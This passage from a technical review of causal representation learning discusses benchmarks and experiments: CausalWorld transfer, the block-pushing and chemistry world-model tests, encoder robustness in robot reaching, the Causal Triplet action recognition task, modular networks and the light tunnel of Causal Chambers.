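The pushing task gives the clearest results under a shift. Agents trained with a fixed start and a fixed goal could handle new starting positions, probably because they had already moved the block around a lot during training, but they did poorly with new goals. Agents trained with varied goals could handle both. When everything varied, agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. They may have needed more training. There may also be no single strategy that works in all these conditions, since the agents could not observe which values the simulator had drawn.

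These results come from three 2017 and 2018 algorithms with no built-in representation of objects, so they don't show what robots can do today. They are also weak evidence about CRL, because the pushing agents received the true state of the scene as a list of numbers and did not have to find variables in images. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains its own method on the same kind of list.

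Researchers have also been slow to use CausalWorld for its main purpose. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists two methods tested for transfer on the benchmark, but *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) reports no known earlier study that used it with transfer between tasks and the design of training schedules as a primary aim.

All the tasks share one robot, one physics engine and rigid blocks. The interventions change the values of variables but not the laws that connect them. Passing every test in range B would therefore show that an agent was robust to new values, but not that it could cope with a new causal structure.

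### Choosing the causal graph

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two simple environments that produce images and are designed to let researchers vary the causal structure itself.

In the chemistry environment, five coloured objects stay in place. An action sets the colour of one object, and every object downstream of it in the causal graph then draws a new colour from a probability table. The experimenter chooses the graph, and the study compared three:

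- In a collider graph, all the other objects affect a single one, so an action can change at most one object besides its target.
- In a chain, each object affects the next, so an action on the first can change the other four.
- In a full graph, each object affects all later ones directly.

In the physics environment, blocks of different weights move on a grid, and a heavier block can push a lighter one but not the reverse. In one version, darker blocks are heavier, so a model can infer the weight of a block it has never seen. In another, colours are matched to weights arbitrarily, and the model has to learn which colour goes with which weight. A third version also gives each weight its own fixed shape.

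Ke and colleagues compared four kinds of world model, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An ordinary autoencoder and a VAE compress the whole scene into one code. A graph neural network has a separate code for each object and models interactions between pairs of objects. A modular model also has a code for each object, plus a separate network per object that takes all the other objects into account. The researchers set the size of every model's code according to the true number of objects, which a real robot would not know in advance.

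The models received two main scores. The ranking score is the percentage of cases in which the predicted code is closer to the code of the true next scene than to any other code in a large pool. For the planning score, a program uses the world model to predict the result of each possible action, picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, and repeats this until it should have reached a target arrangement.

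Ke and colleagues conclude that explicit structure and modularity help a model learn causal relations, but the planning scores only partly support this. The table shows success rates in the physics environment for targets five random moves away. The models were trained with a contrastive loss, which teaches a model to tell the true next state from other states. A planner with access to the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

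| Version | Blocks | Random actions | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker means heavier | 3 | 1% | 5% | 68% | 13% |
| Darker means heavier | 5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Colour stands for weight | 3 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Colour stands for weight | 5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed shape for each weight | 3 | 1% | 45% | 21% | 73% |
| Fixed shape for each weight | 5 | 0% | 9% | 74% | 78% |

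In three of the six settings, no model did much better than random actions. The modular model did well only when each weight had its own shape. In that version, the same shape wins every encounter in every episode, so a model can memorise the outcomes without learning to infer weight from appearance. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. The graph network's 68% has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, which suggests some runs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

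A model that ranks scenes better can be worse at reaching targets. In a test with three blocks whose shade showed their weight, the modular model ranked the correct scene first in 91% of predictions ten steps ahead, compared with 72% for the graph network. But the modular model reached only 7% of the targets ten moves away, while the graph network reached 66%.

An early version of the chemistry environment shows one way a ranking score can mislead. The objects started each episode in random positions, and most models scored very well. But scenes from different episodes almost never had the same objects in the same places, so a model could find the right scene by encoding positions and shapes and ignoring colour, without learning a single arrow of the graph. When the researchers fixed the positions across episodes, the ranking scores fell sharply. Reisach and colleagues found the same kind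 of accidental clue in simulated tables of data.

With fixed positions, the models did best on the collider graph. On the chain graph, the autoencoder and the modular model had nearly the same ranking score one step ahead, about 17%. At five steps, the modular model was slightly better (5.3% against 4.4%). Randomness in the colours lowers these scores, since even a perfect model cannot predict a random draw. Ke and colleagues report that the modular model did best at planning in nearly all the chemistry settings.

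The environments are deliberately tiny, with at most five simple shapes, and use only hard interventions. The planner also relies on a learned reward predictor, so a plan may fail because of that predictor rather than the world model. These results from small networks therefore cannot show whether modularity helps when the number of objects is unknown. They also don't show that a successful model has learned the graph, because none of the models outputs one. Later tests check whether the parts inside modular networks correspond to separate mechanisms.

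### Which encoders lead to robust policies

Training policies takes a lot of compute, so a quick test that identifies good encoders in advance would be useful. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) looked for one in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 240 encoders on the robot-finger images from the study by Dittadi and colleagues. Half were β-VAEs, and half were models trained on pairs of related images, a method that can produce fully disentangled codes.

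They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies in an adapted, single-finger version of CausalWorld. In the reaching task, the finger has to touch a cube at a random position. In the pushing task, it has to move the cube to a goal. The policy receives the encoder's representation of the camera image and the joint angles and velocities. For pushing, it also receives the goal position.

During policy training, the cube appeared in four of the eight colours in the encoder's training data. The researchers then tested each policy on the other four colours, an OOD1 shift because only the policy has to generalise. They also tested it on colours that were new to the encoder, which is an OOD2 shift. Other tests replaced the cube with a sphere or ran the policy on the real robot.

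Nearly all the policies learned their task, and many performed surprisingly well under the shifts. No encoder was trained on images of a sphere, but every reaching policy brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average when its colours were familiar. Almost 70% of these policies still did so when the colours were also new to the encoder.

Of the tests that take little compute, a simple proxy task worked best. The researchers trained a small network to read the factors from the code and measured its error on images with the same kind of shift the policy would face. They compared this with the policies' rewards using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the encoders in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For reaching with colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between proxy score and reward was 0.80 or 0.89, depending on how the policies were trained.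 For DCI disentanglement, it was within 0.03 of zero.

The proxy also requires much less computing. Learning to reach takes about 1,000 times as much computing as learning to predict the factors, and learning to push takes about ten times as much as learning to reach. Accuracy on familiar images could not replace the proxy under OOD2 shifts because it did not reliably predict reward.

For the OOD1 shift, disentanglement had a weak positive correlation with reward (about 0.12 for DCI). Träuble and colleagues suspected that this was because disentangled codes also tend to be easier to read. They predicted each encoder's reward from how accurately a small network could read its factors. When they subtracted this prediction from the actual reward, the correlation with disentanglement disappeared.

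This adjustment is fair if disentanglement and readability merely happen to occur together, but if disentanglement is what makes a code readable, the adjustment removes part of its real benefit. The conclusion that disentanglement brought little advantage here holds either way, because the correlation was weak even before the adjustment. For the OOD1 shift, the proxy predicted reward less well, and in one of the two training set-ups its correlation with reward disappeared after the same adjustment.

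A policy network might also fail to benefit from disentanglement because nothing encourages it to use only a few coordinates. The researchers therefore trained half the policies with a penalty on the first-layer weights. The penalty made policies more robust, but disentangled codes still had no clear advantage. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped with OOD2 shifts, as it had in the earlier image study.

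The researchers then ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot without further training. The proxy again predicted which ones would do well, especially when computed on labelled photographs of the real robot. The researchers used this score to choose 50 policies and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube on average. Because they selected these policies using labelled images from the real robot, the 80% figure doesn't show how often an arbitrary policy would transfer. For pushing, the researchers show successful episodes on the real robot but give no success rate.

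The task explains much of this pattern. To reach a cube, a policy needs to know where the cube is, and it already receives the joint angles. The proxy's predictive power came mainly from how well the small network could read the cube's position and rotation. Changing the colour or shape also barely changes the physics of reaching. The study used one finger, one object and encoders from a single family, so it cannot show that disentanglement is useless for tasks that combine many factors. It also cannot show how policies would respond to a change in a mechanism, such as the friction between cube and floor. The proxy needs labelled images from the new conditions, so it can't be used to warn of a shift that nobody anticipated.

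### Inferring an action from two images

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) uses household scenes instead of robots. A model is given two images, taken before and after an action such as opening or cleaning something, and has to name the action. The simulated part has 100,000 image pairs from 10,000 indoor environments, with 7 types of action and 24 types of object. The real part has 2,632 pairs from videos that people recorded in their kitchens with head-mounted cameras.

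Many CRL theorems assume that the second image shows exactly the same scene except for the effect of the intervention. Kitchen videos violate this assumption because the camera moves and hands hide objects. Liu and colleagues argue that a person or robot can keep most objects still while changing one, but cannot hold everything else constant.

The benchmark has two kinds of shift. In the first, the test combines familiar actions and objects in new ways. For example, a model trained on doors opening and drawers closing may have to recognise a drawer opening. In the second, the test uses types of object that never occurred in training.

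In both cases a model can use the object as a shortcut. If most of the doors in training are opening, it can answer "open" whenever it sees a door. An ordinary network seems to have done something similar. It recognised 96% of actions in simulated images of a single object, but only 36% when the combinations of object and action were new. The researchers then froze the network and trained a classifier to predict the type of object from the network's representation of the action. The classifier was right 87% of the time, although the action is supposed to be the same whatever the object.

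Liu and colleagues tried two remedies based on the assumptions behind CRL. The first reflects the independence of mechanisms. While one classifier learns to recognise the object from the action code, the rest of the network learns to make this difficult:

loss = error on the action − λ × error on the object

The second reflects sparse shifts. It divides the image code into blocks and penalises changes in the blocks that the action should not affect:

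loss = error on the action + λ × Σ ‖block before − block after‖, summed over the unaffected blocks

Each remedy requires extra information. For the first, researchers need a label for the object and must know beforehand that the object is the source of the shortcut. For the second, they must know which blocks each action may change. In scenes with several objects, the best model in the study received a true mask, which is an outline from the simulator showing which object had changed.

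| Test | Model | Extra information | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, new combinations | ordinary network | none | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| | independence term | object labels | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| | sparsity term | which blocks may change | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| One object, new types | ordinary network | none | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| | independence term | object labels | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| | sparsity term | which blocks may change | 0.94 | 0.54 |
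| Several objects, new types | ordinary network | none | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| | true mask | which object changed | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| | learned object slots | none | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Real kitchens, new types | ordinary network | none | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| | CLIP | none | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| | learned image regions | none | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Both terms raised the average OOD accuracy, but for new combinations the gains were smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were between 0.13 and 0.18. The benefit of the true mask is clearer and shows that a model does better when it is given the right object's location. Finding that object without the mask is still a problem.

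The model with learned object slots had to solve that problem itself. It used Slot Attention, which divides an image into regions and gives each region its own code. The model then matched the regions between the two images. It did worse than the ordinary network on both ID and OOD images. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the ordinary network on the task and kept the slot encoder frozen. But the slot encoder's blurry reconstructions suggest that it had not separated the objects well.

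In the kitchens, all the encoders were frozen and had different pretraining data. A model that divides images into regions and was pretrained on a huge collection from the internet did best, but most of its lead over the ordinary network seems to come from that pretraining. It scored 0.24, the same as CLIP, when the researchers averaged its regions, and only 0.27 when they matched them.

### Representing the action as a difference

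A later method did much better with a simpler idea. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, subtract the code of the first image from the code of the second and give only the difference to the classifier:

δ = code(after) − code(before)

Suppose the first coordinate of a code identifies the object and the second shows whether it is open. Opening a door might change the code from (3, 0) to (3, 1), and opening a drawer might change it from (7, 0) to (7, 1). The difference is (0, 1) in both cases, so the classifier cannot use the object as a shortcut. This works as long as opening something always moves the code by the same vector, even if the factors don't have separate coordinates. Uselis and colleagues found a similar additive structure necessary for recombining concepts.

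Training encourages this with a contrastive term, which pulls together the differences that belong to the same action, and a sparsity term, which favours differences with few non-zero coordinates. For scenes with several objects, the method computes a difference for each patch of the image and uses only the patches that changed most. It needs labels for the actions but not for the objects or the affected blocks.

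With the best encoder for each test, the method's OOD accuracy rose to 0.95 for new combinations and 0.75 for new types of object. In simulated scenes with several objects it reached 0.48, above the 0.42 of the model with the true mask. A better encoder alone does not explain the results for single objects. When Alimisis and Diou put a pretrained vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, into the ordinary model, it scored 0.34 for new combinations and 0.47 for new types, about the same as with the original network. They do not report this check for scenes with several objects, where their method's accuracy depended heavily on the encoder, ranging from 0.30, the same as the ordinary network's, to 0.48.

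Most of the improvement came from the difference-based model itself. On new types of object, it scored 0.67 without either extra term, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary model. It scored 0.75 with both terms and 0.73 when only the sparsity term was removed. These results are good evidence for removing what the two images have in common, but weak evidence that an explicit preference for sparse changes helps. Alimisis and Diou also say they cut the gap between ID and OOD accuracy from 0.56 to 0.21, but 0.56 was the gap for the weakest earlier model. The best earlier model had a gap of 0.42.

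They also report that the model learned which actions are opposites without anyone labelling them as opposites, because the vectors for "open" and "close" point in exactly opposite directions. Subtraction makes this almost inevitable, since swapping the two images of a door opening gives a door closing and changes the sign of the difference. The finding shows that the model is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned how the actions are related.

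In the real kitchens, the new method's OOD accuracy was 0.34, twice that of the ordinary network. Its ID accuracy was also higher, at 0.59, so the gap of 0.25 was the same as for the ordinary network. But the new method kept 58% of its accuracy under the shift, compared with 40% for the ordinary network. Alimisis and Diou acknowledge that both accuracies are still too low for practical use.

*Causal Triplet* is visually much richer than the block worlds, but its task is still narrow. In the simulated scenes, objects have only two states, such as open and closed, and the real data come from a small set of kitchen videos. The complex scenes have no labels for the true causal factors, so when a model gives a wrong answer, it is unclear whether the encoder failed to represent the change or the classifier failed to identify it from the representation. A model can also recognise that someone opened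 a drawer without being able to predict what will happen if it opens one itself. Finally, the same word can cover changes that look very different, such as opening a book and opening a fridge, and a method that represents every "open" by the same vector may fail on such cases.

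## Tests of whether modular networks separate mechanisms

In the block-pushing tests by Ke and colleagues, a modular world model had a separate network for every object, yet it reached few targets unless each weight came with its own shape. A modular design evidently doesn't settle what the modules learn. Researchers often run together three claims about such networks:

- The architecture has modules, which are parts with their own parameters.
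- The modules specialise, so that each handles a distinct mechanism in the data.
- Specialisation improves OOD performance.

We can check whether an architecture has modules by reading its design. To check whether those modules specialise in different mechanisms, we have to know the true mechanisms. To show that specialisation improves OOD performance, we also need a comparison that changes the specialisation and as little else as possible. A network can have modules without specialisation, since one with ten modules may use only one of them. Conversely, ordinary networks can behave in a partly modular way. When one factor in an image was outside its training range, the networks tested by Schott and colleagues could still infer the other factors.

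### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, introduced an architecture for sequences such as videos, based on the independence of mechanisms. It was meant for systems like two balls that move separately except when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network keeps one state, a list of numbers that it updates at every time step, and any number can influence any other. To keep k independent processes fully separate, a fraction (k − 1)/k of these connections would have to be exactly zero, which is 90% for ten processes.

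A Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIM) network has several modules, each with its own state and its own parameters. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every module uses attention, a learned weighting of relevance, to compare its state with the parts of the input. The input includes an extra, empty element.
2. The modules compete. A fixed number of them become active, namely those that put the least weight on the empty element.
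3. Each active module updates its state using its own parameters and what it read from the input. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all the modules, again through attention, and add the result to their own states.

In one OOD test, the network reads a short string of characters followed by a series of blank inputs, and then has to reproduce the string. With 50 blanks, as in training, every network had an error of 0.00. With 200 blanks, the error was still 0.00 for the RIM network, but rose to 0.54 for a transformer and to 3.56 or more for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

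In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on 14 × 14 pixel images and then classified larger ones. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIM, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIM, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIM, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM (600 units) | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
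| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

All three RIM networks have six modules, but only the one with four active modules has a large advantage, so having modules can't explain it. The network with five active modules did worse than the LSTM on 19 × 19 images. More competition doesn't always improve results either, since the network with no competition did better on the larger images than the one with five active modules.

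Other tests changed the number of objects. After training on videos of four bouncing balls, the networks watched 15 frames with six to eight balls and predicted the next 35. The RIM network predicted them much better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap. The RIM network also did better when trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. In a task where an agent has to fetch an object, the RIM agent was perfect when the distracting objects were familiar. With new distractors it was no longer perfect, but it still did far better than the LSTM agent.

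These results are good evidence that the architecture helps under these shifts, but weaker evidence that specialisation is the reason. For the copying task, Goyal and colleagues show that the pattern of active modules changes during the blank phase. But copying hardly requires separate mechanisms, because an inactive module's state doesn't change and can therefore preserve the string for 200 steps as easily as for 50. In an experiment on Atari games, removing the competition for input lowered the scores substantially, but they stayed above the LSTM's, so some of the benefit comes from something else.

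The tests also changed the length of a sequence or the number of balls, but not the laws of motion (CausalWorld's interventions have the same limitation). None of these tests changed a mechanism and checked whether only its module had to adapt.

### Data made from known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules so that they could measure specialisation directly. In the simplest version, a label c picks one of R equally common rules, and the network receives c and two random numbers:

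y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

Each rule has its own α and β. The researchers made similar data for attention networks, where the rule determines which items in a sequence to look up and how to combine them, and for recurrent networks, where the rule determines how to update a state. Some networks predicted y, and others predicted only its sign.

The researchers compared a single network with three modular systems of about the same size. Each modular system had one module per rule, and its output was an average of the modules' answers, with weights set by a step called routing. In the first system, the researchers fixed the routing in advance so that each rule always went to its own module. The second learned its routing from the rule label alone. The third, which used the most common design, learned its routing from the label and the other inputs together.

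They trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules. For the OOD tests, they drew inputs from a wider distribution, and for attention and recurrent networks they also lengthened the sequences from 10 items to as many as 30. The table shows how often each system was the best of the four. The ID column gives the published overall shares. The OOD column averages the results for each kind of network in the same way, using the longest sequences.

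| System | Best of four, ID | Best of four, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Routing fixed to the true rules | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Routing learned from the rule label | 20.5% | 28.9% |
| Single network | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Routing learned from all inputs | 7.3% | 3.1% |

The usual modular design ranked first less often than any other system, but it beat the single network in 59.6% of direct comparisons on ID data and 60.5% on OOD data. Both results are possible because, where modules helped, one of the other two modular systems usually did even better. Mittal and colleagues add that the usual design's margin over the single network was often small.

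The results behind this average also varied widely by type of network. When the task was to predict y itself on OOD data, the usual design beat the single network in every comparison between networks without memory or attention, but in only 5.6% of comparisons between recurrent networks.

A large enough single network can compute anything the modular systems can, so the differences come from which solutions training finds. But we can't credit the whole advantage of fixed routing to specialisation, because a system that doesn't have to learn its routing is also easier to train. Mittal and colleagues mention ease of optimisation as a possible reason for the success of modular systems. None of the four systems tested used fixed routing that assigns examples to modules by an irrelevant feature. Such a system would be a useful control because it would be easier to train but would not have the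 specialisation.

### How one module can take over both rules

A case with two rules shows why training may not produce specialised modules. Let the rules be

rule 1: y = x₁ + x₂ and rule 2: y = x₁ − x₂.

In a specialised system, one module computes the sum, the other computes the difference, and the routing uses the rule label to choose between them. But every module also receives the rule label, so a single module can compute x₁ + s · x₂, where s is 1 under rule 1 and −1 under rule 2. This is correct for both rules. If the routing always gives this module a weight of 1, the training loss is zero, as in the specialised system. The other module is never used, and using it would not lower the loss.

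Training can push a system towards this outcome, which researchers call collapse. The learning signal that reaches a module's answer is proportional to the module's weight in the output, so a module with a small early lead tends to improve faster and can gain more weight.

Hiding the label from the modules and using it only for routing would rule out this solution, but it would not force the modules to specialise. For example, one module could compute x₁ + 2x₂ and the other x₁ − 2x₂. Weighting their outputs by 0.75 and 0.25 gives rule 1, and swapping the weights gives rule 2. Both modules then contribute to both rules, again with zero loss.

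Mittal and colleagues measure collapse and specialisation separately. If p(m) is module m's average share of the weight, their measures of collapse are

average collapse = R / (R − 1) × Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

worst collapse = 1 − R × (smallest p(m)).

One of their measures of specialisation uses the mutual information I between the module and the rule:

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

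All three are zero for a perfectly specialised system. In the two-rule case, they give these values:

| Routing | Training loss | Average collapse | Worst collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One module handles both rules | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical modules share both rules equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, both modules are fully in use but neither has specialised, so a measure of collapse isn't enough. A second measure compares the routing with the nearest one-to-one assignment of rules to modules, and a third captures whether module use shifts when some rules become more common.

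Both systems with learned routing collapsed to some degree and specialised poorly, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Learning the routing from the label alone helped only slightly. Fixed routing also helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the single network often matched or outperformed the modular systems.

Collapse need not hurt performance on the shifts in this study, because the module that computes x₁ + s · x₂ is correct for inputs of any size. Collapse would be a disadvantage if rule 2 changed to y = x₁ − 2x₂, because the module would have to learn the new rule without losing rule 1, whereas a specialised system could retrain only one module. Mittal and colleagues changed the inputs but not the rules. They call their OOD settings the simplest possible and note that the results often correlated strongly with ID performance.

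### Tasks without labelled rules

These data suit modules unusually well. Every output follows exactly one rule, the input includes the rule's label, and there are as many modules as rules. So there is one correct way to divide the rules among the modules, and the researchers can measure how far a network departs from it.

Natural tasks rarely have one agreed division into mechanisms. A network trained on photographs could divide its work by whether things are living or non-living, or by parts such as wings and wheels. Suppose a model with two modules predicts how cars and bicycles brake and turn, and all four cases are equally common. If one module handles cars and the other bicycles, the model's lack of specialisation is 0 when the researchers define the mechanisms by vehicle and 1 when they define them by manoeuvre. Which division is more useful depends on the shift. Ice changes how both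 vehicles brake, so a separate braking module would be easier to adapt, but a separate bicycle module would be more useful for a new type of bicycle.

On natural images, researchers can still measure whether a modular network performs better. Ballas, Schölkopf and colleagues report in *Neural Attentive Circuits* that their modular network beat a strong non-modular one by about 10% at adapting to a few examples and by about 2.5% in OOD robustness on Tiny ImageNet-R. The gain in adaptation is closer to what the theory predicts. But their evidence that the modules form meaningful configurations is qualitative and comes from a different dataset, so we can't tell how much of either gain is due to specialisation.

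*Are Neural Nets Modular?* uses learned masks to pick out the weights that perform a given function. Earlier methods grouped units by their activity or connections, which left it unclear whether a group performed a distinct function. The modules found in typical networks tended not to encourage compositional solutions, which reuse the same parts in new combinations.

### When modules recombine

Theoretical work since 2023 has examined when training finds modules that also work in new combinations. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* analyses how simple linear modules learn. It starts from the observation that a designer can guarantee that modules are composed but not that they specialise.

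Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, studied tasks that use several modules at once. A "teacher" network holds M sets of weights, Θ₁ to Θ_M, and each task uses a weighted sum of a few of them:

W = z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M

A "student" network of the same form receives only inputs and the teacher's outputs, and has to infer both the modules and the weights z. The researchers prove that, under some technical assumptions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will solve every other combination if three conditions hold:

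- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules, so no group of modules occurs only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module occurs in training, but a student can still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 links all six modules and solves the problem. The additive images in an earlier section needed a similar chain of connections between colours.

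A smaller example shows what goes wrong without the connection. Suppose a teacher has two hidden units with equal output weights. Module 1 gives the units the input weights A and C, and module 2 gives them B and D. If training uses each module only on its own, the student may store module 2 in the reverse order, as D and B, because the order of the units doesn't affect the output. It still solves both training tasks perfectly. But combining the modules requires units with weights A + B and C + D, and the student produces A + D and C + B, so the combination fails even though each module has specialised perfectly on one mechanism.

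One-to-one specialisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of OOD success. The theorem guarantees that the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to linear mixing. A student could store Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂ and still produce every combination by adjusting its weights, much as a predictor can recover size from the 45-degree code. The student would then generalise perfectly even though neither module handles a single mechanism.

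Experiments with limited data mostly agreed with the theory. Schug and colleagues compared hypernetworks, in which one network generates the weights of another, with two methods that have no modules. The hypernetworks were accurate on held-out combinations of the teacher's modules, while the other methods failed. But the hypernetworks did worse than the other methods when one of the teacher's modules never appeared in training, and they generalised poorly when each training task used only one module. The hypernetworks also did better in small grid worlds, where an agent's goal combined a maze, an object, an action and a target area.

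The condition on the student's size is hard to meet in practice, because nobody knows the number of true mechanisms in a natural task. A little spare capacity helped training. But when tasks used each module either fully or not at all, recovery became noticeably worse once the student had more than twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden units as the teacher. Accuracy also fell when test tasks combined more modules than the training tasks did. The theorem applies only to a student that fits the training tasks perfectly, and it does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce one.

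*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar division to reasoning in language models. It treats recovering reusable skills from examples and recombining them correctly as separate problems, and gives sufficient conditions for the first.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) checks both what the modules learn and how well the network generalises. The networks had to learn functions of the form

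f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)].

The modular network processed each input in a separate block before combining the blocks' outputs, and it generalised far outside the training data. When f was a Gaussian, such as one proportional to exp(−x₁² − x₂²), the blocks' outputs were correctly quadratic. However, the designers had given each block its own input, so the network didn't have to learn how to divide the computation.

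Specialisation can also develop without built-in modules. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models are organised like the human brain, and cites earlier image networks that developed separate subnetworks for faces and objects. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025), transformers learned sequences from an artificial grammar. A specialisation score measured how much a layer's attention varied with an item's place in the grammatical structure. Specialisation rose quickly early in training, levelled off, and was refined further as OOD generalisation emerged. This timing is consistent with specialisation helping the network generalise, but both could also result from longer training. A more direct test would be to disrupt the specialised layers and measure whether OOD accuracy falls more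 than ID accuracy.

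## Tests on real systems with known or controlled causes

A laboratory device can produce real measurements whose causes are known, as they are in a simulator. A computer sets the inputs, and a camera and sensors record the results. Researchers have less control in a randomised experiment, where they set only one cause, the treatment, to estimate its effect.

### The light tunnel

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann presented two such devices in 2025, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, which they called Causal Chambers. The light tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end. The light passes through two polarisers, filters that transmit only light vibrating in one direction, and then reaches a camera. In the tests of CRL, a computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Sensors measure the two angles, the current the lamp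 draws, and the light before, between and after the polarisers.

The polarisers scale the brightness at the camera by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀.

The first term is Malus' law. It equals 1 when the polarisers are parallel, one half when they are 45 degrees apart, and zero when they are at right angles. The small constant β₀ is included because real polarisers never block all the light. The dimming also differs between colours, which distorts the image's colour when the polarisers are nearly at right angles.

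This formula contains only the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by ten degrees doesn't change the brightness. But the polarisers' frames reflect some light, forming a halo at the edge of the image that depends on each polariser's position separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images, as many identifiability theorems require.

The tunnel's mixing function is simpler than that of most rendered scenes. The colour settings affect the pixels almost linearly, except where the camera is overexposed. But the tunnel's data also contain noise that a typical renderer lacks. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second. This flicker interacts with the camera and the light sensors in complicated ways, and the sensors add their own noise. The relative strength of these two noise sources at the camera depends on the polariser angles,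 so a model that adds the same kind of noise to every image would be wrong.

Gamella and colleagues first checked that the images contain enough information to predict the five inputs. They trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images and tested it on 500 others. Its R² was 0.976 on the data for the first two methods below and 0.914 on the data for the third. CRL methods don't receive these labels, so we shouldn't expect them to match these scores.

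### Three methods, real and simulated images

The researchers chose one method from each of three families and ran it on the tunnel's real data and on a simulated copy. To make the copy, they trained a small network on 108,900 other tunnel images to draw a noise-free image from the five inputs, and computed the sensor readings from physical formulas.

| Method | Extra information it receives | Real data | Simulated copy |
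|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | separate data from an intervention on each input | MCC 0.285, SHD 7.6 | MCC 0.891, SHD 2.0 |
| Multiview | several kinds of measurement, and which part of the code they share | recovers colour but not the angles | about the same |
| CITRIS | which input an intervention changed at each time step | R² 0.092 | R² 0.120 |

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues (2023) assumes that the factors follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. The mixing function can be nonlinear, but the method's code and original experiments assume it is noise-free. Gamella and colleagues drew the tunnel's inputs from a suitable causal model and shifted the mean of one input at a time. This gave six environments of 10,000 images each, including one without interventions.

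The method recovered the factors fairly well from simulated images and hardly at all from real ones. Its graphs missed one true arrow on the simulated images and an average of 3.8 on the real ones, where five runs produced very different graphs. The researchers gave every estimated graph the true number of arrows, which a user without access to the true graph would not know. Because they fixed this number and counted a reversed arrow as two errors, SHD here is twice the number of true arrows missed.

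The multiview method, which Dingling Yao, Francesco Locatello and others published in 2024, compares different measurements of the same event. Factors that influence both measurements should end up in a shared block of the code. The theory allows the factors to follow almost any smooth distribution but requires each measurement to be an invertible function of the factors that influence it. In the tunnel, the image depends on all five inputs, while the lamp's current and the first two light sensors depend only on its colour settings. Comparing these two views should isolate colour, and comparing the image with one of the angle sensors should isolate that angle.

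The method recovered colour in the first comparison but failed to recover the angles in the other two. In a search over training settings, one typical setting gave an R² of 0.809 for red, 0.705 for green and 0.882 for blue, but only 0.383 and 0.378 for the two angles. The theory would suggest the opposite. The current and light sensors violate the invertibility requirement, since different colour settings can give similar readings, while an angle sensor satisfies it almost perfectly because its reading is a linear function of the angle.

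CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from sequences, assumes that each factor depends only on the previous time step, and allows for noise in the images. For this test, red and the first angle followed random walks, green moved towards the previous value of red, and blue moved towards the previous value of green. The second angle moved towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the 100,000 time steps, the computer also set one randomly chosen input to a random value.

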